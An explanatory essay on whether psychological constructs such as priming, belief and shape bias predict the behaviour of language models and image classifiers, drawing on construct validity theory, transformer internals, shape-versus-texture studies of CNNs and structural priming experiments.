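# Using psychological constructs to explain neural network behaviour: description after the fact or predictive theory?

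## What a psychological construct is, and what it would take for one to explain a network

Large language models are neural networks that produce text one piece at a time. They learn their behaviour from large amounts of text, not from hand-written rules, so researchers have to study a trained model to explain what it does. They often draw on cognitive psychology, the study of memory, attention, perception and reasoning in people. They write that a model was primed, that its working memory was full, or that its attention failed, and they use the same vocabulary for networks that classify images.

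In psychology, priming is a change in the response to one stimulus caused by an earlier, related stimulus. If a language model assigns a higher probability to the word "nurse" after a sentence about a doctor than after a sentence about bread, then "the model was primed" is true by definition. It's less clear that anyone learns more from that statement than from the measurement. If priming is a process that also operates in other situations, a researcher can work out what the model should do in those situations and test it. If the word only labels the rise in probability, it is a post hoc description, because the researcher has applied a construct to a known result without using it to predict one not yet observed.

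### Constructs in psychology

A psychological construct is an unobserved capacity or process that psychologists posit to explain a pattern of behaviour across several tasks. For example, people lose track of long lists of digits and of long sums done in their heads, and psychologists posit working memory, a single limited store, to explain both.

The classic account of when it is legitimate to posit a construct is Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when an experimenter tells them they have failed a psychology exam. Anyone can use the test to predict sweaty palms without a construct. Claiming that the test measures proneness to anxiety introduces one, and the scores are then open to rival interpretations. The test might instead measure academic ambition, in which case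 the correlation should be different when the experimenter makes students sweat by threatening their finances.

Cronbach and Meehl then add more imaginary findings. The scores correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, at 0.55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt a person's thinking, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. They hardly correlate with social class or vocational aims, which counts against interpreting them as a measure of ambition. Anxiety proneness is the best interpretation because the theory of anxiety accounts for all the correlations that appeared without implying any that didn't. Cronbach and Meehl call the system of laws that connects constructs to one another and to observations a nomological network. Construct validity is the accumulated evidence for reading a score as a measure of a construct, and it depends on how well the laws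 in that network hold.

They consider a new construct justified if it yields laws that observation then confirms, or if it reduces the number of laws needed to predict the same observations. A construct that predicts nothing new can therefore still be justified if it replaces ten separate generalisations, but a new name for a single result meets neither condition. They dismiss constructs that meet neither, writing that "Rationalization is not construct validation."

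Psychologists have not always met this standard. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack argues that few of them test constructs the way Cronbach and Meehl advised, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. A construct borrowed for a language model may therefore have had few established links to other constructs or to observable behaviour even in psychology.

Even a well-supported construct needs fresh evidence when the subject is a machine. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, uses "measurement phantom" for a statistical regularity in a model's output that researchers mistake for a psychological phenomenon. In one of Lin's examples, GPT models seemed to have human-like preferences in moral dilemmas, such as saving more lives, until other researchers changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" and many of the preferences reversed. A model can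 also score low on extraversion in a personality questionnaire and then write highly extraverted answers to open-ended scenarios. But test scores do sometimes match what a model writes. Lin also describes a test that measures a model's positive and negative associations with 5,000 neutral words, without asking the model to describe itself. Its scores correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of text the model later wrote.

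### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of network that *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes in detail. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, and most experiments measure this probability.

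Researchers usually report its logarithm. The probability of a whole sentence is a product of many small numbers, and logarithms turn the product into a sum:

$$\log p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

A log-probability closer to zero means that the sentence was more predictable for the model. This gives experimenters a graded response, a little like a reaction time, even for sentences the model would almost never produce.

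Inside the network, each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the original 2017 transformer). The vectors pass through a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers. Each layer has a self-attention step followed by a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately.

Self-attention is the operation by which each position takes a weighted average of information from other positions. To compute the weights, the network derives three vectors from each position: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$, rescales the scores so that they are positive and add up to one (the softmax function), and uses them to average the values:

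$$\alpha_{ij}=\mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),\qquad \text{output}_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the key vectors. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", large weights from "it" to "chicken" and "road" bring information about both nouns to the pronoun's position. The engineers who named this operation "attention" borrowed the word from psychology, but the shared name is not evidence that the weights behave like human attention, which would need to be tested in separate experiments.

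A layer contains many attention heads, parallel units that each compute their own self-attention weights. The original transformer had eight per layer. Different heads can capture different relations. For example, one might link pronouns to nouns while another detects repeated words.

The condition $j\le i$ in the sum is the causal mask, which stops any position from receiving information from later tokens. A person who reaches the end of a confusing paragraph can rethink its beginning, but a transformer does not revise the vectors it computed for the beginning. Only later positions can use the information that followed. The order of a prompt therefore matters in ways that have no exact counterpart in a human reader.

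Layers add to the vectors and do not overwrite them. Engineers call these additions residual connections. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the vector after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell=h_{\ell-1}+\Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}}+\Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

After the last layer, one more matrix and a softmax turn the vector into next-token probabilities. Since the vector is a sum with a term from every component, a researcher can delete one term and run the rest of the network without it.

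That is the basic form of ablation, which means disabling part of a network to see which behaviour changes. The course slides *NLP1 Intro to Interpretability 2025* (2025) give a small example. A model reads that a war lasted from 1732 to a year beginning with 17, with the last two digits missing, and gives "35" a probability of 0.40. When the output of one component is multiplied by zero, the probability drops to 0.15. The component evidently matters for this answer, but it may matter for many other behaviours too, so a convincing ablation also needs to show that some other behaviour is unaffected. Zero is also an unnatural output for a component, so researchers often substitute the component's output from a different text, a method called activation patching.

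Training history matters as well as architecture. A base model has learned only to predict text. An instruct model is the same model after further training to follow instructions, which often includes rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024), in *CogBench*, ran 35 models through seven experiments from cognitive psychology. In one, the player pumps up an imaginary balloon for money and loses everything if it bursts. The base model LLaMA-2-70 and its chat version earned the same score but their risk-taking was opposite, so "LLaMA-2 is cautious" would have been true of only one of them.

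### Where psychological constructs sit

Some researchers explain a model's behaviour in psychological terms, while others explain the same behaviour from what the model was trained to do, or from its individual heads and neurons. The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that any information-processing system can be studied at three levels. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies this scheme to language models and illustrates it with bird flight. The first level is the aerodynamic problem that any flying animal has to solve, the second is the patterns of flapping and soaring that solve it, and the third is the muscles, bones and feathers that carry out those patterns.

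| Level | Question | In a language model | Applied to the doctor and the nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does the system solve, and what would the best solution be? | The training objective, mainly next-token prediction | In real text, does a mention of a doctor make "nurse" more likely? |
| Algorithmic | What representations and processes approximate that solution? | Patterns of error, similarity judgements, associations | Does reading "doctor" leave related words easier to produce for a while? |
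| Implementation | What physically carries out those processes? | Neurons, attention heads, circuits | Which heads carry information from "doctor" to the later position? |

Ku and colleagues place the methods of cognitive psychology at the algorithmic level, and most psychological constructs belong there too. These constructs are claims about processes that researchers infer from behaviour. Psychologists found, for instance, that people confirm "a canary can sing" faster than "a canary can fly", and inferred that the mind stores the second fact a step further away, under "bird". Researchers can make the same kind of inference about a model whose internals they can't inspect. When they asked GPT-3 to rate how similar pairs of musical tones were, the ratings fell as the tones moved apart and rose again at the octave. A helix fits that pattern best, as it does for human listeners.

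A computational-level account starts from the problem a system was trained to solve and the best solution to it. A mechanistic account starts from the network's parts and their interactions, and researchers test it by intervening on those parts. Neither has to compete with a psychological explanation. The word "doctor" might raise the probability of "nurse" through a fading trace, and a fading trace might also be a good way to predict text. The accounts compete only where they imply different results. Ku and colleagues also concede that neural networks blur the line between the algorithmic and implementation levels, which makes sense because nobody wrote an algorithm separately from the weights.

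### Description or prediction

In *Machine Psychology*, Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) propose studying language models with behavioural experiments modelled on those of psychology. Each experiment tests a hypothesis of the form "if the system has construct X, it will show behaviour Y, and otherwise Z". They hope the constructs will let researchers predict how a model generalises, how it would perform after different training, and where it will fail.

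Four questions show how far a given construct has got towards that goal.

1. Does it only redescribe a known result?
2. Does it yield a novel prediction, meaning a result that someone derives from the explanation before anyone has looked for it?
3. Does it yield a discriminating prediction, one on which a rival explanation disagrees, so that the result counts for one and against the other?
4. Does it pick out internal parts whose ablation changes the behaviour as expected?

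Suppose, with invented numbers, that "nurse" has a probability of 0.06 after the sentence about the doctor and 0.02 after the one about bread. Calling this difference "priming" describes it in other words without explaining it.

Suppose the researcher now commits to the theory that reading a word makes related words more active, and that this activity fades as more words come in. The theory predicts that two hundred words of unrelated text between "doctor" and the test position will shrink the effect. If nobody has tried this, the prediction is novel. Confirming it would support the theory only a little, because a more ordinary explanation predicts the same result. Passages that mention doctors tend to mention nurses soon afterwards, but less so once the topic has drifted, and a model trained to predict text would have learned that pattern.

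The researcher can tell the two explanations apart by keeping the distance short and inserting a line that marks the start of a new, unrelated document. If only the number of intervening words matters, most of the effect should survive. If the model has learned what tends to follow what in real text, most of the effect should disappear, because a mention of a doctor in one document is poor evidence about what the next one will contain.

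Suppose the researcher tests the internal parts by finding six heads that put large weights on "doctor" at the test position and ablating them. If there is a single priming process, the probability of "nurse" should fall back towards 0.02 and "butter" should lose its advantage after "bread", while the model's grammar stays intact. Ablating six randomly chosen heads should reduce neither effect. If the doctor effect disappears and the bread effect doesn't, "priming" has been used for two different mechanisms. The term might still be a useful guide to behaviour, but a finding about one pair of words would be weak evidence about another.

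Lin recounts a study by Strachan and colleagues that made this kind of comparison. They gave language models a test of faux pas, in which a character says something hurtful without knowing a crucial fact. LLaMA2-70B beat both humans and GPT-4. Its score could have reflected a fine understanding of other minds, or a simpler tendency to answer that the character didn't know, whatever the story. The researchers wrote new versions in which the story implied that the character did know, so that the two explanations predicted different answers, and the model failed to adjust.

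GPT-4 had the reverse problem on the same test. When asked directly whether the character knew, it gave no definite answer, but when asked which was more likely, it answered correctly. Psychologists call this the difference between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. The distinction is fair, and Hagendorff and colleagues recommend it for language models, but it also lets a defender of any construct blame any failed prediction on performance. That explanation is only useful if it leads to a further test that the construct could have failed, such as the reworded question.

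### A worked case: belief

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested the construct of belief with something close to the first three questions. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains: whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, whether a given player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would have the higher result. For every case they asked 16 questions, three about how likely something was and thirteen that called for a decision.

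The hypothesis was that a single hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision $j$ they assumed

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\Pr(\text{yes})=\alpha_j+\beta_j\,\mathrm{logit}(z),\qquad \beta_j>0$$

where $\mathrm{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Since $\beta_j$ is positive, a stronger belief can only make "yes" more likely. This restriction does a lot of the work. As Smolin and Wilder point out, one number can encode any behaviour at all if the rules that lead from the number to the answers are free enough, and then calling it a belief would be empty.

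They inferred $z$ from some of the answers and predicted the rest. For the strongest models, the predictions put a pair of cases in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder posed equivalent decisions in three ways (as a probability threshold, as penalties for each type of error, and as a bet), fitted their formula to two of them and predicted the third. They also fitted it to two domains and predicted the remaining one. The strongest models stayed highly predictable, with roughly 60 to 80% of the variance explained, but weaker models did not. So "belief" is a useful construct for some networks but not others, even when the questions are identical.

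The evidence against rival explanations is weaker. Smolin and Wilder tried a version with two hidden numbers and another with more flexible curves, and neither made detectably better predictions. This rules out some alternatives of the same general type, but it doesn't rule out the sceptical view that the models have learned from text which probabilities go with which decisions. Smolin and Wilder grant that someone could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

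They also found that the belief depends on the reasoning the model has already written, as well as on the model itself. In two models, they sampled several stretches of reasoning about the same case and then asked for a probability several times after each one. About half the variation in the answers came from differences between the reasoning texts. They did not look for the heads or neurons that carry $z$, so nobody can yet say whether an ablation that changed the model's stated probabilities would change its bets to match.

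## Shape bias: a finding about children's word learning applied to image classifiers

When young children learn a new name for an object, they tend to apply it to other objects of the same shape. Psychologists call this the shape bias. In 2017, researchers at the AI company DeepMind tested for it in networks that classify images. The shape bias is a much narrower construct than belief, and a few dozen pictures are enough to measure it. It also led other researchers to make the testable prediction that networks with more shape bias would cope better with damaged images.

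### How children extend a new word

A child who hears "dax" for the first time while looking at a wooden toy can't tell whether the word has to do with the toy's shape, material or size. In an experiment described in Scientific American, Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones studied what children assume by naming one toy and then bringing out seven others. Some had the same shape but were larger or smaller, some were the same size but made of cloth or sponge, and some matched the first toy in size and texture but not in shape. For each one the researcher asked, "Is this a dax?" By about age two, children extend the name to the toys with the same shape.

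In *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation*, Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues review the thirty years of research that followed. The number of words a child says predicts the bias better than age does. When experimenters taught young children the bias early, the children's noun vocabularies grew faster outside the laboratory. Children who start talking late don't show the same bias. So in children the construct is linked to other observations, as construct validity requires.

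The bias also changes with the task. If the object has googly eyes, English-speaking three-year-olds match objects by texture as well as shape. If the experimenter calls a non-solid substance "some dax", children attend more to material.

Psychologists disagree about the cause. *To have and to hold* describes one account in which children learn associations between how people use words and how objects look, and a rival account in which the cause is children's knowledge of what objects are for. On either account, children differ because they have learned different things.

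### The same test for a network

In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proposed treating such findings as ready-made hypotheses about networks and testing them with specially chosen images.

Their networks did one-shot learning, which means labelling a new image using a single labelled example of each category. The simpler of their two systems used Inception, a network trained to classify photographs from ImageNet into 1,000 categories. Inception turns each image into a vector. The system stored the vectors of the labelled examples and gave a new image the label of the example whose vector was closest to its own.

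Each test used three images. The probe was the object to be named, and the two labelled examples were an object of the same shape in another colour and an object of the same colour in another shape. In one triple the probe was a silver tuning fork, the shape match a black tuning fork and the colour match a silver guitar capo. The shape bias is the proportion of $N$ probes that receive the label of the shape match:

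$$B_s=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat y_i=y_i^{\text{shape}}\right]$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the label the system gives to probe $i$, and the bracket equals 1 when the two labels agree and 0 otherwise. A value of 0.5 means no bias in either direction.

Linda Smith, one of the psychologists behind the original experiment, supplied photographs of objects from her laboratory's studies, which formed ten triples, each on five backgrounds. Ritter and colleagues added thirty triples from an internet image search. Inception's shape bias was 0.68 on the laboratory objects and 0.97 on the internet images. Their second system, a Matching Network, takes Inception's vectors as input and learns to compare them. Its bias was 0.70 and 1.00 on the same two sets, respectively.

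The prediction was novel and correct, but it did little to distinguish an explanation based on child psychology from one based on the training objective. ImageNet's labels mostly name kinds of object, and objects of the same kind tend to share a shape more reliably than a colour. Anyone reasoning from the training objective would have expected the same result without knowing anything about children. Ritter and colleagues themselves attribute the bias partly to the statistics of the labels.

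### Identical networks with different biases

The researchers trained Inception 15 times, changing only the random seed that sets the network's initial weights, and unexpectedly found that shape bias varied between the networks. All 15 reached almost identical accuracy on ImageNet, but their shape bias on the laboratory objects averaged 0.628 with a standard deviation of 0.049. The correlation between bias and accuracy was only 0.15, which is indistinguishable from zero with 15 networks. The bias appeared early in training and then kept fluctuating within each network, by up to three standard deviations. Matching Networks inherited the bias of the Inception network they used.

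Someone who builds a fruit classifier on top of Inception needs it to respond to colour. They could not tell from accuracy, the standard measure, which of the 15 networks would be the worst choice, but the psychological test revealed a difference between them.

But the theory behind the test had not predicted that difference. Both accounts of the bias in children attribute it to what the child has learned, and these networks had all been trained on the same images, so if anything they should have had similar biases. The spread is easier to explain from the training objective, which rewards correct labels regardless of how the network would choose between shape and colour, a choice that ImageNet never requires. Ritter and colleagues give roughly this explanation, though they also offered it only after seeing the result.

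The spread between seeds is also easy to overestimate. One standard deviation is about two and a half of the 50 triples, which contain only ten sets of objects. The bias also fluctuates during training, so part of the difference between two seeds may come from when training stopped. The networks did respond differently to these images, but a larger set would better show how far the difference extends.

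Ritter and colleagues used the network finding to predict that adults' shape bias should be unrelated to how well they learn words from one example. They stated that they had not found the mechanism in the network, and suggested ablation as a next step.

### Shape against texture

A year later, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) seemed to show the opposite. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs), including Inception, scan an image with small filters. The researchers used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface appearance of another, to make 1,280 "cue-conflict" images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and CNNs then assigned each image to one of 16 categories.

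Geirhos and colleagues defined shape bias as the share of answers that matched the shape, counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture. People scored 95.9%. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, scored 22.1%, and GoogLeNet, which belongs to the Inception family, scored 31.2%.

The two studies are compatible because one tested shape against colour and the other tested it against texture. A network can place a black tuning fork closer to a silver tuning fork than to a silver capo and still classify a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. The studies also used different measures, since one compared the distances between three images and the other recorded the category the network assigned. Saying that a network has a shape bias is therefore incomplete without naming the feature that shape was tested against. The same is true of children, as the googly eyes showed.

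Geirhos and colleagues also looked for the cause in the training data. They tested networks that can only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an object's outline. On ImageNet, the correct label was among these networks' top five guesses 70% of the time. The researchers then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category, and the same kind of network reached only 10%. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%. So the architecture can learn to classify by shape, but training on ordinary ImageNet does little to encourage this.

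Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, got a similar shift without paintings. The usual training procedure crops each photograph at random, which often cuts off part of the object's outline. They used gentler crops, distorted the colours, added blur and noise, and trained for longer. ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 62.2%, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. They also found that the later layers of ordinary networks contain more information about shape than the final answers reflect, so a network with a low shape bias may still represent shape.

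### Does more shape bias make a network more robust?

People rely on shape and can recognise objects through fog, noise and blur. This suggests that a network with more shape bias should perform better on images with these distortions, even without training on them. Geirhos and colleagues found that their network trained on repainted images outperformed the ordinary one on almost every distortion they tried, and they attributed this to its shape-based representation.

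The exception was blur, which does not fit that explanation well. Blurring removes fine texture and leaves much of the outline, so relying on shape should help most with blurred images. Geirhos and colleagues suggested that the paintings had given the network too much fine detail to rely on.

A rival explanation was that repainting helps by making the training images far more varied, since many kinds of variety make networks more robust. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, tested the two explanations by training networks on edge maps, which are black-and-white drawings of an object's contours. Edge maps contain shape but no texture, and they don't add any variety of style. These networks should therefore be robust if shape bias explains the improvement, but not if variety does.

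The networks were small CNNs that learned 20 ImageNet categories. One was trained only on photographs. The others were trained first on a special set of images, then on a mixture of those and ordinary photographs. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on clean images. The table shows how many of 100 cue-conflict images each network classified by shape or by texture, and its average accuracy over 15 types of corruption.

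| Special training images | Classified by shape | Classified by texture | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (photographs only) | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

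The network trained on edge maps classified four times as many images by shape as the ordinary one, yet it was slightly less robust. The most robust network had the second-lowest shape count. Across all six networks, the correlation between shape count and robustness is about −0.04. Six networks are too few to estimate a correlation, but the pattern is hard to explain if shape bias causes robustness. Every network trained on repainted images was more robust than the two that weren't. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that style variation produces the robustness and that the shape bias is mostly a byproduct. They found similar results with 200 categories and with other architectures.

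Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, examined the same question in 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in how they were trained. Earlier comparisons had often mixed architectures, so an advantage of the architecture could be mistaken for an advantage of shape bias. With the architecture fixed, networks with more shape bias were consistently less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

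Some of the 48 networks had been through adversarial training, which uses images deliberately altered to fool the network. Among these, robustness rose with shape bias up to a point and then fell. Among the others, networks with a stronger shape bias were better at recognising sketches and other artistic renditions, which lack the usual textures, but were no more robust to corruption. Shape bias therefore predicts some of the networks' performance, though much less than Geirhos and colleagues had hoped.

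### Remeasuring the bias

A defender of the prediction could object that these studies measured shape bias badly. Mummadi and colleagues partly address this, because they also tested networks on images cut into a 4 by 4 grid and shuffled, which destroys the overall shape. Performance dropped most for networks trained on edge maps in this test too. But Gavrikov and Keuper used only the cue-conflict images, which have serious faults.

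Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in cue-conflict images. Agreement about the textures was only 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The shape bias score also doesn't reflect how accurate a network is overall. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%.

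Their replacement shows shape and texture in separate images and checks how high the network ranks the right label among all its possible answers. ResNet-50's texture bias was 0.77 on the old test and 0.49 on the new one, where 0.5 is neutral. The new test also has a weakness, because its shapes and textures come from different categories. It compares how well a network recognises a clock by its outline with how well it recognises brain coral by its surface, so a neutral score depends partly on which categories the researchers picked.

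In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed either shape or texture from images and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept. They avoided images with conflicting cues because a network might follow texture when the two disagree and still need shape to recognise an ordinary photograph. To remove texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges. To remove shape, they shuffled pieces of the image. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy without texture, but 28% when they shuffled the pieces of a 6 by 6 grid. People kept 98% and 76%. Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, meaning the contours of an object's parts.

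Ten months later came another reversal. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, pointed out that shuffling might simply do more damage than smoothing. To put both kinds of damage on one scale, they described each image by a fixed set of hand-designed features and calculated $J$, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by a transformation is then

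$$\text{SDI}=1-\frac{J_{\text{transformed}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

When Jiang and colleagues matched the damage, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blurring, which removes texture, than from warping, which removes shape. This again suggests that the networks rely more on texture. However, besides matching the damage, they also changed the transformations, using blur instead of the edge-preserving filter and warping instead of shuffling. Four of the five CNNs lost more from blur even before the matching, so some of the reversal may come from the new transformations. They acknowledge that their conclusion holds only for the transformations, networks and images they used.

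After almost a decade, researchers still disagree about whether a standard CNN relies more on shape or on texture, and the answer has changed each time someone changed the stimuli. Children's shape bias also varies with the task, but psychologists can predict much of that variation from the child's language and the kind of object. Nobody has a comparable theory for networks that predicts which test will give which result.

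In Burgert and colleagues' comparison, CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, came closest to people. It kept 76% of its accuracy after the 6 by 6 shuffle, the same as the human participants. With chat models that accept images, users can say in the prompt what to look for. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that prompts mentioning shape or texture moved these models' bias in the corresponding direction without much effect on accuracy. Synonyms for the two words also worked to some extent. A shape-bias score for one of these models therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

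## Structural priming: does hearing one sentence form make a model expect it again?

People tend to reuse the form of a sentence they have just heard, even when they talk about something else. Psychologists call this structural priming. They have two theories of its cause, which make different predictions about which sentences should have the largest effect. Researchers have used those predictions to test language models.

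### The effect in people

English has two common ways to describe giving something to someone. "The girl gave the boy the ball" is the double-object form, because two noun phrases follow the verb. "The girl gave the ball to the boy" is the prepositional form. Suppose a person hears one of these sentences (the prime) and then describes a picture of a baker handing a cake to a lady. A double-object prime makes the description (the target) more likely to be "The baker gave the lady the cake", while a prepositional prime makes "The baker gave the cake to the lady" more likely.

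The two primes describe the same event with the same nouns and verb, so the speaker must carry over something about how the words were arranged. In people, the effect doesn't depend on repeating small words such as the extra "to" in the prepositional prime. It also occurs with primes that make no sense, such as "the waitress brunks the book to the monk", and in bilinguals it can cross from one language to the other. Psycholinguists conclude that people represent a sentence's structure partly separately from its words and meaning.

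One theory of structural priming is residual activation, in which a structure that someone has just used stays active for a while and is easier to use again. The other is implicit learning, in which people constantly predict what they will hear and adjust their expectations in proportion to their error. Only the second theory implies that surprising primes should have larger effects. "Give" occurs more often in the double-object form ("gave the boy the ball"), so the less common form ("gave the ball to the boy") should produce stronger priming. Experiments on people have found this pattern, called the inverse frequency effect. Some psychologists think both processes operate.

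### Measuring priming in a model

A researcher can give a model a prime followed by a target and add up the log-probabilities of the target's tokens. The priming effect for a structure $X$ is the difference between two such sums:

$$\text{PE}(X)=\log P(T_X\mid P_X)-\log P(T_X\mid P_Y)$$

Here $T_X$ is a target with structure $X$, $P_X$ is a prime with the same structure, and $P_Y$ is the same prime rewritten in the other structure. With invented numbers:

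| Target | After prepositional prime | After double-object prime | Priming effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional | −40.2 | −40.9 | 0.7 |
| Double-object | −41.3 | −41.0 | 0.3 |

A difference of 0.7 means that the matching prime made the target about twice as probable, since $e^{0.7}\approx 2$. The increase in the second row is about 35%. Each row compares the probability of the same target after different primes, so it doesn't matter that the prepositional target was more probable to begin with.

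Structural priming requires both rows to be positive. If a double-object prime made later sentences of any form more probable, the second row would be positive and the first negative. A researcher who looked only at the second row would mistake this general bias towards one kind of prime for structural priming.

### The first large demonstration

Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, applied this measure to Prime-LM, a corpus of about 1.3 million prime-target pairs that they generated from templates. The corpus covers the two forms above and active and passive sentences. In its core part, the prime might be "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney" and the target "The professor sent the tea to the band". The two sentences share no noun or verb, and their articles and prepositions differ too. The researchers also excluded pairs whose words people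 readily associate with each other. An induction head, which looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token, would find no repeated word in such a pair.

Most of the eleven transformers tested showed some priming for most structures, but only the two largest versions of GPT-2 had a positive average effect for all four. In GPT-2 Large, the matching prime made the target more probable than the mismatching one did in 65% of prepositional pairs, 72% of double-object pairs, 61% of active pairs and 81% of passive pairs. Without priming, each figure should be about 50%.

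Sinclair and colleagues then tried several manipulations that psychologists had already used on people. In GPT-2 Large, the effect shrank when unrelated sentences came between prime and target, and grew as the number of matching primes rose from one to five. The effect usually remained, though sometimes weaker, when one of the two sentences contained a longer noun phrase such as "the awful tea from Spain". This suggests that the model had picked up more than a fixed sequence of parts of speech.

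The model behaved less like people when the primes were nonsensical. After sentences like "the iron threw the hero to the chocolate", the priming effect turned negative for active and prepositional targets and shrank for the other two target types. The model's representation of structure therefore seems to depend on meaning more than a person's does.

### Which words carry the effect

Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, repeated the measurement on eight models, including versions of Llama-2, Falcon and Mistral, and found that priming was lopsided. On the core pairs, only 26 to 38% of items showed positive priming for both the double-object and the prepositional structure, and items with stronger double-object priming tended to have weaker prepositional priming.

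To find out why, they calculated the effect for each token of the target separately:

$$\text{PE}(X,i)=\log P(T_{X,i}\mid P_X,T_{X,<i})-\log P(T_{X,i}\mid P_Y,T_{X,<i})$$

These values add up to the effect for the whole sentence. The targets "The baker gave the lady the cake" and "The baker gave the cake to the lady" share their first four words. If a double-object prime makes "baker" more probable, that raises the measured double-object priming and lowers the measured prepositional priming by the same amount, even though the two targets don't yet differ at that word. Part of the lopsidedness was therefore an artefact of the measure. When Jumelet and colleagues counted only from the fifth word, the correlation between the two effects in Llama-2's chat version weakened from −0.76 to −0.52.

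The models showed the most consistent priming late, at the word that opens the second noun phrase after the verb ("to" in one target, "the" in the other). People already show priming at the noun before that, where "lady" or "cake" shows who or what comes first. Jumelet and colleagues had expected the same of the models. They didn't find priming at that noun in the core pairs, but they did when prime and target shared a verb.

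### The inverse frequency effect in models

Jumelet and colleagues next ran a regression on 30,000 pairs to see which properties of the sentences predicted the size of the effect. Two of these properties tested the inverse frequency effect. One was the prime's surprisal, which is its negative log-probability and so is high for unexpected sentences. The other was how strongly the model preferred to use each verb in one form over the other:

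$$\text{preference}(v)=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{s\in V}\left[\log P(s^{\text{prepositional}})-\log P(s^{\text{double-object}})\right]$$

where $V$ is a set of sentences containing the verb $v$.

As in people, more surprising primes had larger effects for both structures. Also as in people, verbs that preferred the prepositional form produced stronger double-object priming, and verbs that preferred the double-object form produced stronger prepositional priming. The regression explained about a quarter of the variation, and its strongest predictor was word overlap. In the models, the effect of overlap extended to shared prepositions and articles, which make little difference to people.

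Unlike "the model was primed", this was a novel prediction. Psychologists had derived the effect from a theory of human learning, and nothing in the original priming results for models required it. Two independent studies then found it in models at about the same time. The same literature was a poorer guide to which form primes more strongly. People usually show stronger priming for the prepositional form, but the models showed stronger priming for the double-object form. Jumelet and colleagues suggest that this is because the prepositional form is more probable in the models for most verbs, which makes double-object primes more surprising. That would fit the theory, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

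In the other study, *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2024) used the inverse frequency effect to distinguish error-driven learning from simple residual activation. They reasoned that if a model shows the effect, something in it must respond to prediction error, because residual activation would be equally strong for expected and unexpected primes. As a check, they first trained the smallest GPT-2 on each prime, which is error-driven learning by construction, and the effect appeared.

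They then put the prime in the prompt without updating the weights. For each of 22 verbs, they measured how much the model favoured prepositional targets after a prime with that verb. The inverse frequency effect implies that this preference should fall as the verb's own preference for the prepositional form rises, giving a negative slope. None of the three GPT-2 models showed a reliable slope. Llama-2's slopes were all negative, but often too noisy to distinguish from zero. GPT-3's were reliably negative when the recipient was a pronoun, as in "gave him the ball", but not when it was a noun. Jumelet and colleagues had fitted one regression to all their models, including GPT-2, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

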